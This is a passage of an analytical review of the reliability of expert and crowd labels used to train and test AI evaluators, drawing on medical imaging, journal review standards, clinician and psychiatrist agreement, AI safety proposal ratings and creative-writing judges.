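Recent models still have trouble at new hospitals, though how much varies widely between studies. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of model on each of four public collections. Those trained on NIH images had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.92 on other NIH images but only 0.48 to 0.54 on images from Stanford, which is no better than guessing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier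 errors at a new hospital?*, also tested NIH-trained models on Stanford images, but their AUCs fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 and from 0.844 to 0.803. These models did better on images from Hanoi than on NIH images.

Since both teams moved models between the same two institutions, the move alone can't explain a fall to the level of guessing. The teams also trained their models differently, covered different diseases and used different labels. Chapagai and colleagues tested against the consensus of several radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan tested against labels that software had extracted from written reports. Two radiologists who checked a sample of those labels from Stanford rejected about half of them.

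Both studies found that cut-offs chosen on one dataset worked poorly on another. The better of Chapagai and colleagues' two models still ranked Stanford's patients well for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the cut-off chosen on NIH data, it flagged only one of the 121 Stanford patients who had oedema, or 0.8%, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, models usually made the opposite error and flagged nearly everybody. A developer can't predict the direction of the error, and Chapagai and colleagues advise resetting cut-offs on a local sample before using a model.

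The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme in which an AI system recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's cut-off and 13.0% after local adjustment. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the adjusted rate.

A lower score at a new hospital may also mean that the patients there are harder to diagnose. Wang (2025) found in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* that X-ray models do worse on patients who seemed likely to be ill before the scan. A model could therefore lose accuracy when moved from a clinic to an intensive care unit, even if both used identical standards and equipment.

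### Journals and prizes

Journals differ in what they require of a paper, and some publish their criteria. Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* treat the evidence as the more important of the two. Reviewers should accept a paper that meets both criteria even if its significance is modest, according to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. The older *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) is stricter, and its *Reviewer Guide* calls for a significant contribution that differs enough from earlier work to deserve publication. The *Acceptance Criteria* of DMLR, a related journal about data, also include a minimum standard for significance.

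Reviewers who followed these rules exactly would produce labels like these:

| Paper | TMLR | JMLR |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound and important** | Accept | Accept |
| **Sound but modest** | Accept | Reject |
| **Bold claims, weak evidence** | Reject, or ask for smaller claims | Reject |

A rejection from TMLR usually means that the evidence didn't fully support the claims, while one from JMLR may mean only that the paper made a small advance. An evaluator trained on both journals' decisions, without being told which journal made each one, would mark down sound, modest papers for something TMLR doesn't treat as a fault. TMLR should still reject a paper with exciting claims and weak evidence, so its standards aren't low.

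Reviewers may not follow a journal's written criteria. Many researchers review for several venues and could favor novel work even at a journal that has told them to disregard novelty. A fair test would be to send the same papers to both journals, as NeurIPS did with its two committees. Comparing the papers each journal publishes can't replace that test, because authors probably send their more ambitious work to the more selective journal.

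Literary prizes have looser criteria but narrower entry rules. The Booker Prize is for the best sustained work of fiction written in English and published in the United Kingdom or Ireland. The Pulitzer Prize for Fiction is for distinguished fiction by an American author, preferably about American life. A Booker jury following its brief would give no credit for an American subject, while a Pulitzer jury might use one to choose between two equally good novels.

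The entry rules matter even more for training data. British authors aren't eligible for the Pulitzer fiction prize, so a developer who treats every non-winner as a rejected item would teach the evaluator that British novels are bad. A list of winners can also mislead about eligible books. In 2012 the Pulitzer jury nominated three novels as the year's best, but the board, which makes the final choice, gave the prize to none of them. A developer using only the list of winners would count all three as rejected.

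A prize's standard is hard to learn from its winners. The Booker Prize has had about 60 winners since 1969, and a new panel of judges chooses each year. A run of historical novels among them might reflect the prize's standard, the tastes of a few judges or what publishers happened to submit.

### When the rule changes

An institution's standards can also change over time. Before 2017, American doctors diagnosed hypertension from 140/90, so a record from 2015 would list a patient at 135/85 as not having it. A record from 2018 would list the same patient as having it. If 40% of a developer's records are from before the change, the pooled data will give this patient a 60% chance of hypertension, even though the old and new guidelines each give a definite answer.

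Old labels in a test set also distort scores. An evaluator that applies the current rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every old record between the two cut-offs, and one that has learned the outdated rule will score higher.

If the records include the blood pressure readings, the developer can repair the labels by applying the new rule to the old numbers. Category names alone may not be enough. Europe cut its categories from seven to three in 2024, according to Medicom's *Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure and hypertension*. The old "optimal" category covered everything below 120/80. Some people in that category now count as non-elevated and others as elevated because their second number is 70 or more, so the developer can't tell which new category applies from the word "optimal" alone.

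The risk estimate behind a cut-off can also change. The American Heart Association's *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* bases treatment decisions on a new set of risk equations called PREVENT. If a patient's old file records a risk of 11%, the new equations may give a different figure for the same person.

Other labels keep their name but change their meaning. Until January 2023, the biology journal eLife accepted or rejected papers after peer review. Under a policy it announced, it now publishes every paper it reviews, along with the reviews and a short assessment of the findings' significance and the strength of the evidence. Publication in eLife therefore no longer shows that a paper passed review, only that editors chose to review it. The new assessments are more useful to a developer than the old accept-or-reject decisions because they record significance and evidence separately. *The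 first year of a new era* (Behrens, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) looks back on the change.

Prizes also change their standards. The Booker excluded American novelists until 2014, and Paul Beatty became the first American to win it in 2016. In its early years, the Pulitzer Prize for novels was for the book that best presented "the wholesome atmosphere of American life". An evaluator trained on those early Pulitzer winners might mark down a bleak novel that a modern jury would admire. Someone would have to judge the novels again, because they can't be relabelled by formula as blood pressure readings can.

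### When to state the rule and when to pool

Where the records contain the underlying measurement, the developer can keep it separate from the decision rule. In the two-hospital example, a model could learn to predict each patient's risk from the combined records, and each hospital could then apply its own cut-off. Pooling the records does no harm here because the hospitals agree on which patients have a 15% risk and differ only on what to do for them. A hospital can also change its policy without anyone retraining the model.

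Records often contain only verdicts, in which case the developer should give the model the rule that produced each one, such as "this hospital treats above 20%" or "this journal accepts modest contributions", along with the date. A rule is better than the institution's name because the name also indicates how ill a hospital's patients usually are, which could lead the model to take the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. The name is also no help at a hospital the model has never seen. A model that has learned what a cut-off means could in principle apply a new one, such as 15%, though it may not be able to if it has seen only two rules.

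Pooling makes most sense when institutions ask the same question, or when none of them has enough cases alone. TMLR and JMLR both want sound evidence, so a developer could combine their reviewers' comments on soundness while keeping judgments of significance separate. Zech and colleagues' results also give pooling some support. Their model trained on two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while the models trained on one scored 0.725 and 0.756. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance. A developer who pools should first make each label equally common at every site, since doing so removed most of the benefit of recognising the hospital.

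Much of what a literary jury values is unwritten, so the prize and year are the best available description of its standard. Pairing each winner with books from the same shortlist at least ensures that the same judges considered both under the same rules.

Whichever method they choose, developers should include an institution that contributed no training data in the test. If Zech and colleagues had used only their mixed test set, they would have reported an AUC of 0.931 for a model that scored 0.733 on the NIH's patients alone.

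## How far experts agree when they label data for AI

Peer reviewers and pathologists disagree while doing their usual work, but experts who label data for AI have a less familiar task. They judge a machine's output, often against a rubric written for that task. A developer can try to increase agreement by training the experts together, asking them narrower questions or having them discuss their differences. Researchers have audited labels from psychiatrists, physicians, professionals in 44 occupations and AI safety researchers, and large disagreements remained despite all of these measures.

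### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the invented case of Dr Adams and Dr Brown. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four language models answered every message, giving 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and comparing practice ratings. They then rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

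Agreement was poor on every factor. The table gives the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active listening** | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| **Practical next steps and encouragement** | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| **Relevance** | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| **Correctness** | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
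| **Empathy** | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| **Severity of harm (5 = none)** | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| **Likelihood of harm (5 = none)** | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| **Boundaries** | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

The boundaries factor, which had the lowest ICC, covers how clearly a reply explains the model's limits and when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. In a later interview, C said they gave high grades only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two psychiatrists hold incompatible views of how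 an AI should behave, and doubt that more training or discussion would change that.

The rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. It gives a 2 to a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. If they had answered separate questions about disclaimers and referrals, they might have agreed on both. They could still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer would have known what the disagreement was about.

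Averaging makes such a label worse. A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which in the rubric means a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, and neither psychiatrist thought the reply fit that description. Subtracting each rater's average, which works for a harsh conference reviewer, doesn't help much here because C gave so many 2s that at least 85% of the possible preference pairs from C's boundary scores would be ties.

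Jafari and colleagues overstate the conflict over boundaries. They interpret a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha treats raters as interchangeable, so it can fall below zero when some raters consistently score higher than others, even if they all rank the replies identically. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings agreed a little.

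Jafari and colleagues also seem to misread C's scores for harm. C gave the highest averages on both harm factors, which they take to mean that C found the replies more dangerous than the other raters did. But a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C was the most relaxed rater about harm, while being the strictest on disclaimers and empathy. That combination may also be a coherent position.

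### How much three raters can show

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would then seek help or close the chat, and C about whether the reply suited the person's culture and circumstances. Psychiatrists hold such views, and the scores for boundaries match what A and C said. But people who explain their scores afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were.

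Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same score again. This hardly matters for C's boundary scores, because C gave 92% of replies the same score and so can't have been very inconsistent. On correctness or relevance, some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent, as Jackson and colleagues found pathologists to be when they read the same slides twice.

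The small panel is a bigger problem. On boundaries, A and B differed by only 0.28 points on average, so most of the disagreement came from C. If the three were a random sample of psychiatrists, the share of the profession with C's standard could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. In fact, Jafari and colleagues chose them for their different specialties and outlooks, and all three had trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues fairly call the study an existence proof. It is good evidence that qualified experts can apply stable, conflicting standards after training on the same rubric, but it can't show how common such conflicts are.

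Suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most, were among the topics the experts disagreed about most. On average, a psychiatrist's rating differed from the mean of all three by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points. However, replies about hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide, and each topic had only nine messages, so other messages might have given a different order. Who did the rating also mattered more than the topic, since the gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is small beside the 1.69 points that separated A from C on boundaries.

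### Physicians who judge one criterion at a time

HealthBench, the test of clinical conversations, comes with a much larger set of expert labels. Physicians read an AI system's reply and decided whether it met one written criterion, on a subject such as emergency referrals or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pair, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

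Two physicians who judged the same case therefore agreed about 78% of the time. But 77% of all the judgments were "met", so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.38.

To find out why labels varied, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. The physician's overall leniency explained 2.4% of the variance, and the criterion explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and equate it with Kahneman's pattern noise and occasion noise, which would mean that all of it is disagreement.

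The 81.8% can't all be disagreement, because the model has no term for the case being labeled. Suppose one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells them to rest. Two physicians who agree perfectly will both mark the first reply "met" and the second "not met". The labels differ because the replies do, but the model includes that difference in the remainder.

Another of their figures allows a rough separation. When labels are coded as 1 and 0, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree about it. That rate was 0.22 and the total variance was 0.181, so:

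share of variance within cases = (0.22 / 2) / 0.181 ≈ 61%

Leniency accounts for 2.4 of the 61 points, leaving about 59 for other disagreement. Subtracting those 59 from the 81.8 leaves about 23 points, which are differences between cases that the physicians agreed on.

| Source of variation in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| **Disagreement due to a physician's overall leniency** | 2.4% |
| **Other disagreement about the same case** | about 59% |
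| **Some criteria are harder to meet than others** | 15.8% |
| **Agreed differences between cases** | about 23% |

The main finding still holds after the correction. Differences in leniency account for only about 4% of the disagreement, and a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts was about 7 percentage points from the average. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by 0.06 percentage points. A developer would gain almost nothing by looking for harsh or lenient labellers in this group.

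Replacing the most disputed criteria wouldn't reduce disagreement much, because which criterion physicians were applying explained only 4–7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. The share of cases on which they split ranged by topic from 19% for hedging to 30% for asking about missing context.

Developers would also like to predict which cases physicians will disagree on, so they could send those to more physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this with simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, and got an AUC of 0.58, only a little better than guessing. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the full text, did no better than guessing. For now, the practical way to find disputed cases is to ask a second physician.

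### Missing information and real uncertainty

The presence and type of uncertainty in the user's message did make a clear difference. A separate group of physicians had recorded both for 711 of the conversations. Some messages left out context or were ambiguously worded, which a follow-up question could have cleared up. Others raised questions that medicine hasn't settled.

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of a split among the physicians by 2.55, enough to raise a 20% chance of a split to 39%. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01. Physicians can be unsure of the right treatment and still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. Psychiatrist B said that when information is missing, raters have to imagine who will receive a reply and may imagine different people.

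A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age, history and medication to each case. The gain might be smaller than expected from the odds ratio, because uncertainty from missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Messages with missing information may also be graded more often on criteria about asking for it, which were the most disputed anyway.

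### Why only one of these studies found clear camps

Jafari and colleagues found strong, lasting differences between psychiatrists, while Borgohain and Mariathas found physicians who looked nearly interchangeable. Part of the contrast arises because Borgohain and Mariathas gave each physician a single leniency figure across all 34 criteria. The same calculation would hide most of the differences between the psychiatrists, because psychiatrist C was the harshest rater on boundaries and the most generous on harm. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is 0.82 for boundaries, but only 0.08 when all eight factors are pooled.

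A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about everything else would also have an ordinary leniency figure, and their disagreements with colleagues would be counted in the 59%, along with lapses of attention. Adding a term for each physician's response to each criterion would identify such physicians. The 186 physicians made an average of 327 judgments each, or about ten per criterion, which may be enough to try this.

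The two groups also answered different kinds of question. A psychiatrist who scores empathy from 1 to 5 has to decide what counts as empathy and how much of it is enough. The physicians only had to decide whether a reply met a criterion that other physicians had already endorsed, and people who disagree about good care can often agree on something as specific as whether a reply mentioned an ambulance.

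An unusual rater also has more effect on a small panel. Psychiatrist C supplied a third of the psychiatrists' ratings, while an equally unusual physician would supply about half a percent of the HealthBench labels and barely affect the total.

The HealthBench physicians may therefore differ in outlook as much as the psychiatrists do. Narrow criteria make labels more consistent partly by shifting disagreement to an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the criteria and sets their point values. An audit of the labels alone won't detect that disagreement.

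### Whole pieces of professional work

Breaking a task into narrow criteria isn't always practical, and much professional work is good or bad as a whole. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real tasks for *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, from professionals in 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared finished pieces of work by people and by AI models, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so haste can't explain much of their disagreement.

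In GDPval, two professionals comparing the same two pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. If graders were equally likely to choose either piece, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, which makes kappa about 0.42. That is slightly higher than the kappa for HealthBench's physicians, even though the physicians agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is rough because GDPval's graders could also declare a tie.

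OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the professionals' choices, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5% below the agreement between humans. But when experts agree with each other 71% of the time, the best possible grader might agree with them as much as 82% of the time, so this one could be 16 points short. OpenAI doesn't treat it as a full substitute for professionals and recommends having humans compare the work.

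The 71% agreement rate doesn't show whether professionals disagreed because they hold different standards or because they made mistakes. The results suggest that standards matter. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as correct calculations. Graders who care more about presentation than accuracy would tend to prefer Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5, so which model comes out ahead depends partly on how many such graders took part.

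Some of the agreement may also have little to do with quality. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the professionals could sometimes guess who had done the work. If they shared an opinion of a model, they would agree more often for that reason alone. The tasks came with full instructions and reference files, and professionals would probably agree less about work done from a vague brief, given how much missing information divided the HealthBench physicians.

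### Researchers who discuss their disagreements

Discussion is the obvious remedy for slips. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it on a subject where no experiment could quickly settle who was right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores.

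Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair. This precaution is important because partners may converge on each other's views, as members of the NIH-style grant panels did.

The table shows how often researchers agreed with members of the other pair about which of two proposals for the same question was better, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

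| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| **Medium** | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| **Strong** | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| **All** | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't raise this figure. Baig and colleagues report an improvement from 53% to 68%, but they compare all the judgments before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards.

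After discussion, agreement among confident judgments alone rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons, this rise could easily be luck. Of the 58 comparisons after discussion, 30 used the preferences of a single researcher, whose agreement rate was 62%. Baig and colleagues point out that averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion adds something beyond averaging. That figure comes from 44 comparisons, so it is uncertain too. Discussion might plausibly help most when researchers stay confident, because their judgments have held up against at least one colleague's objections.

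Recordings of the discussions show what the researchers disagreed about. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| **Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely** | 23% |
| **Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty** | 21% |
| **One researcher misread the proposal** | 17% |
| **One researcher didn't know of earlier work** | 9% |
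| **Both found the text confusing** | 6% |
| **Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question** | 5% |
| **Other** | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which a conversation can often correct. Another 44% came from different forecasts or values. In one case, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree.

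Jafari and colleagues never had their psychiatrists discuss the 360 replies with each other, so some of that disagreement may also have come from misreading. Together, the two studies suggest that discussion is worthwhile, mainly because it separates mistakes from real differences.

Low agreement can also produce results that look meaningful. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between model-written proposals and paraphrases of human ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so their choices were close to random. Random choices produce an even split whatever the quality of the proposals, so the result is weak evidence that the model matched human researchers. Baig and colleagues attributed it mostly to noise.

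### What filtering removes

For their test of AI models, Baig and colleagues wanted labels that other researchers would endorse. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83% but cut the number of comparisons from 58 to 18.

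To get more pairs, they matched proposals for different questions, using the scores that the same researcher had given to both. Often no colleague had scored both proposals, so they took one colleague's score for the first and another's for the second, and checked whether those scores favored the same proposal. A few proposals appeared in many pairs, one of them in 40 of the 166, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which colleagues agreed with the label 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where a colleague had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

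| | Collected | In the final test |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposals** | 135 | 50 |
| **Researchers whose preferences became labels** | 10 | 6 |
| **Judgments between proposals for the same question** | about 540 | 18 |

Hardly any of the increase in agreement from 53% to 77% came from researchers changing their minds. After discussion, weak and medium confidence judgments made up four fifths of the comparisons, and agreement on them was 44%. The test leaves out the disagreements that remain among these judgments.

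The remaining pairs are also unusually easy. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3, so most real choices are between proposals that the same person would score at most a point apart. The final test includes no such choices. A model could do well on it by telling very good proposals from poor ones, yet be unable to help a researcher choose between two decent ideas.

Filtering also narrowed the range of opinion. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. A researcher who is rarely sure, perhaps for good reason, has no influence on a test built from confident judgments. Confidence also doesn't prove that a label is right. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the colleagues' comparisons favoured the proposal labelled as worse.

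The 77% probably overstates agreement on new proposals judged in the same way. Baig and colleagues justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement, then measured the final agreement on the same ratings. When they left out the four most frequent proposals, agreement fell to 70%. They also collected ratings on another 24 questions from only four of the researchers, using a slightly different method. Agreement there was much lower, which they took as a sign of lower-quality data. They may be right, but the proposals could also have been harder to judge. Discarding data because experts disagreed about them makes the remaining labels look more reliable.

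Filtering is still reasonable, because a test whose labels are close to random can't measure anything, and 92 fairly reliable pairs are better for comparing models than several hundred unreliable ones. But the rate at which safety researchers agreed about research proposals in this study was nearer 50%, so it would be a mistake to quote the 77% as that rate.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best score would have been about 60%.

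But Fable 5 probably did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it scored 62% when the four most frequent proposals were excluded. It also had an identifiable weakness. The instructions told researchers and models to judge the proposals on their merits, not on how well they answered the question, but models often favored the better answer anyway. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when given the question and 47% without it.

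The gap between 60% and 77% doesn't cleanly compare a model with a person. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to a partner and the models hadn't. One of the test's developers accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The estimate matches the schedule, which allowed 150 minutes for 15 proposals.

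Unreliable labels explain only some of the models' errors. On the 63 pairs where most of the colleagues' comparisons supported the label, Fable 5 matched it only 64% of the time. A low score could mean that a model has poor judgment or that it has a reasonable view of safety research that differs from that of the six people who supplied the labels, and measuring agreement with those people can't distinguish between the two.

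A test scored by results avoids this difficulty. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. Opus 5.5, a model released after Baig and colleagues ran their test, needed less than half as much as the best expert attempts. No expert had to judge the model's choices, because the experiments showed whether they worked. But Sherburn fixed the problems in advance, so the test doesn't cover the choice of what to work on. The importance and novelty of a project were among the main things the safety researchers disagreed about.

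## Training AI to judge creative writing

No experiment can show which of two short stories is better, so an AI evaluator of fiction has to learn from readers' judgments. Its standard therefore depends on which readers its developer asks. Some developers have used votes from an online crowd, and others have used edits by trained writers. The resulting evaluators often disagree.

### Labels from Reddit votes

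The stories in LitBench come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. Nobody there compares two stories directly. Fein and colleagues inferred a preference when two replies to the same prompt had clearly different numbers of upvotes. Because vote counts also depend on a story's length and on how long it has been online, they applied four rules:

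1. Both stories had at least 10 upvotes, and neither was very short or very long.
2. The vote counts differed by at least 25%.
3. The more popular story was the later one, so it won despite having less time to collect votes.
4. Across the whole set, the longer story won half the time. Before this step it had won 65% of the time.

The 43,827 training pairs use stories from before 2023. The 2,480 test pairs use later ones, which the tested models were less likely to have been trained on. The rules about posting times and story length helped more than extra data did. When Fein and colleagues trained small models on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs and no balancing of length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually picked the longer story.

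An untrained Llama model matched the votes 58% of the time, and a Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training on other votes from the forum. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained judges, including some that asked which story Reddit users would upvote. The trained model therefore probably did better because it had learned more about this forum's taste, not because it was better at judging fiction in general. Fein and colleagues first posted these results in July 2025, and newer models may have closed the gap.

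### Whether written reasons help

Fein and colleagues also trained a version that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. Its accuracy was 72%, six points lower. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning, which helps with mathematics, adds noise to judgments about stories. The evaluator may also have learned from GPT-4.1 to favor qualities that the voters did not, since GPT-4.1's own verdicts matched the votes only 70% of the time.

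*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) found the opposite with evaluators that learned from trained writers' edits. Adding written reasons to the training data raised one Llama model's accuracy from 58% to between 67% and 70%. The training data contained only 1,000 edited paragraphs, so the reasons may have supplied information that LitBench's evaluator could get from its much larger set of votes.

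ByteDance's *Beyond Correctness* (2025) makes a stronger claim for reasoning, but its results are weak evidence that reasoning improves a model's judgments. Eleven trained annotators scored its 1,800 pairs of creative texts, which exclude obvious errors and large differences in length. None of the reward models tested had trained on these annotators' labels. Four that give only a score, including one built for mathematics, averaged 52.7% accuracy. Of the three that reason first, one reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but the other two reached only 57% and 63%. General chatbots that reason before answering did no better than those that don't.

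### What a score of 78% means

LitBench's evaluator usually identifies which of two stories this forum upvoted more. Votes, like the readership counts in *StoryAlign*, depend partly on things outside the story. Even readers who ignore those things may want something different from a story than a critic does.

Fein and colleagues trained a very simple model on 32 features of the stories to see what the crowd liked. It predicted 61% of the votes. Stories that dwelt on a character's inner thoughts or had witty dialogue tended to win, while those with long explanations of an invented world or sustained first-person narration tended to lose. Critics might also dislike the long explanations, but few would call first-person narration a fault.

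One prompt asked for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the winning reply, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. It's a good joke, and forum users who read dozens of short pieces in a sitting probably reward good jokes more than a literary magazine would.

The 78% also excludes close contests, because vote counts had to differ by 25%. In a harder test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts. The evaluator picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 American and British readers compared the two. The readers chose the story it had rated best 56.4% of the time, a small margin for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

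### Labels from trained writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu started with 1,282 paragraphs that AI models had written and trained writers had improved. Each edit gives a preference pair in which the edited version wins. They tested their evaluator on five sets of comparisons, and Fein and colleagues later ran LitBench's evaluator on the same five:

| Test set | What it compares | Who judged | Trained on Reddit votes | Trained on writers' edits |
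|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic Mirror** | Human and AI text | Experts | 50% | 100% |
| **Art or Artifice** | AI text with human or other AI text | Experts | 47% | 81% |
| **LAMP-test** | AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 48% | 73% |
| **Style Mimic** | Two human texts | Experts | 67% | 67% |
| **LM Arena** | Two AI texts | Crowd | 54% | 51% |

On the first three sets, the evaluator that learned from Reddit did no better than guessing. Fein and colleagues point out that these sets consist largely of AI text and edited drafts, while LitBench contains whole stories written by people. The Style Mimic results support this explanation. Style Mimic pairs an award-winning author's passage with a trained writer's imitation of it, and the two evaluators did equally well there, as did OpenAI's o1 without special training.

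The evaluator that learned from edits may succeed partly by recognising AI prose. Pangram, a program that only detects AI text, also scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, where the human text is always labelled as better. But Pangram scored 57% on LAMP-test, compared with the evaluator's 73%, so the evaluator also learned something else from the edits. General chatbots often had the opposite bias. GPT-4o matched the Synthetic Mirror labels only 7.5% of the time because it nearly always chose the AI text.

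Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked their evaluator with nine professional writers, who ranked an AI draft, a random revision of it and the revision that the evaluator scored highest. The writers' preferences matched the evaluator's 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the evaluator only 55% of the time. The size of the score gap therefore helps indicate how likely a writer is to agree, and a developer who keeps only the evaluator's choice loses that information.

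### Where trained writers and general readers part

The best comparison of writers and general readers gave both groups the same texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 did the same task using instructions and sample passages, and GPT-4o then did it after further training on the complete works of 30 of those authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better-written passage in each pair without knowing who had written it. The writers never judged their own work.

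| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI passage, models with instructions only** | 27% | 57% |
| **Chose the AI passage, model trained on the author's books** | 58% | 70% |
| **Agreement within the group, instructions only (kappa)** | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| **Agreement within the group, after training on the books (kappa)** | 0.67 | 0.12 |

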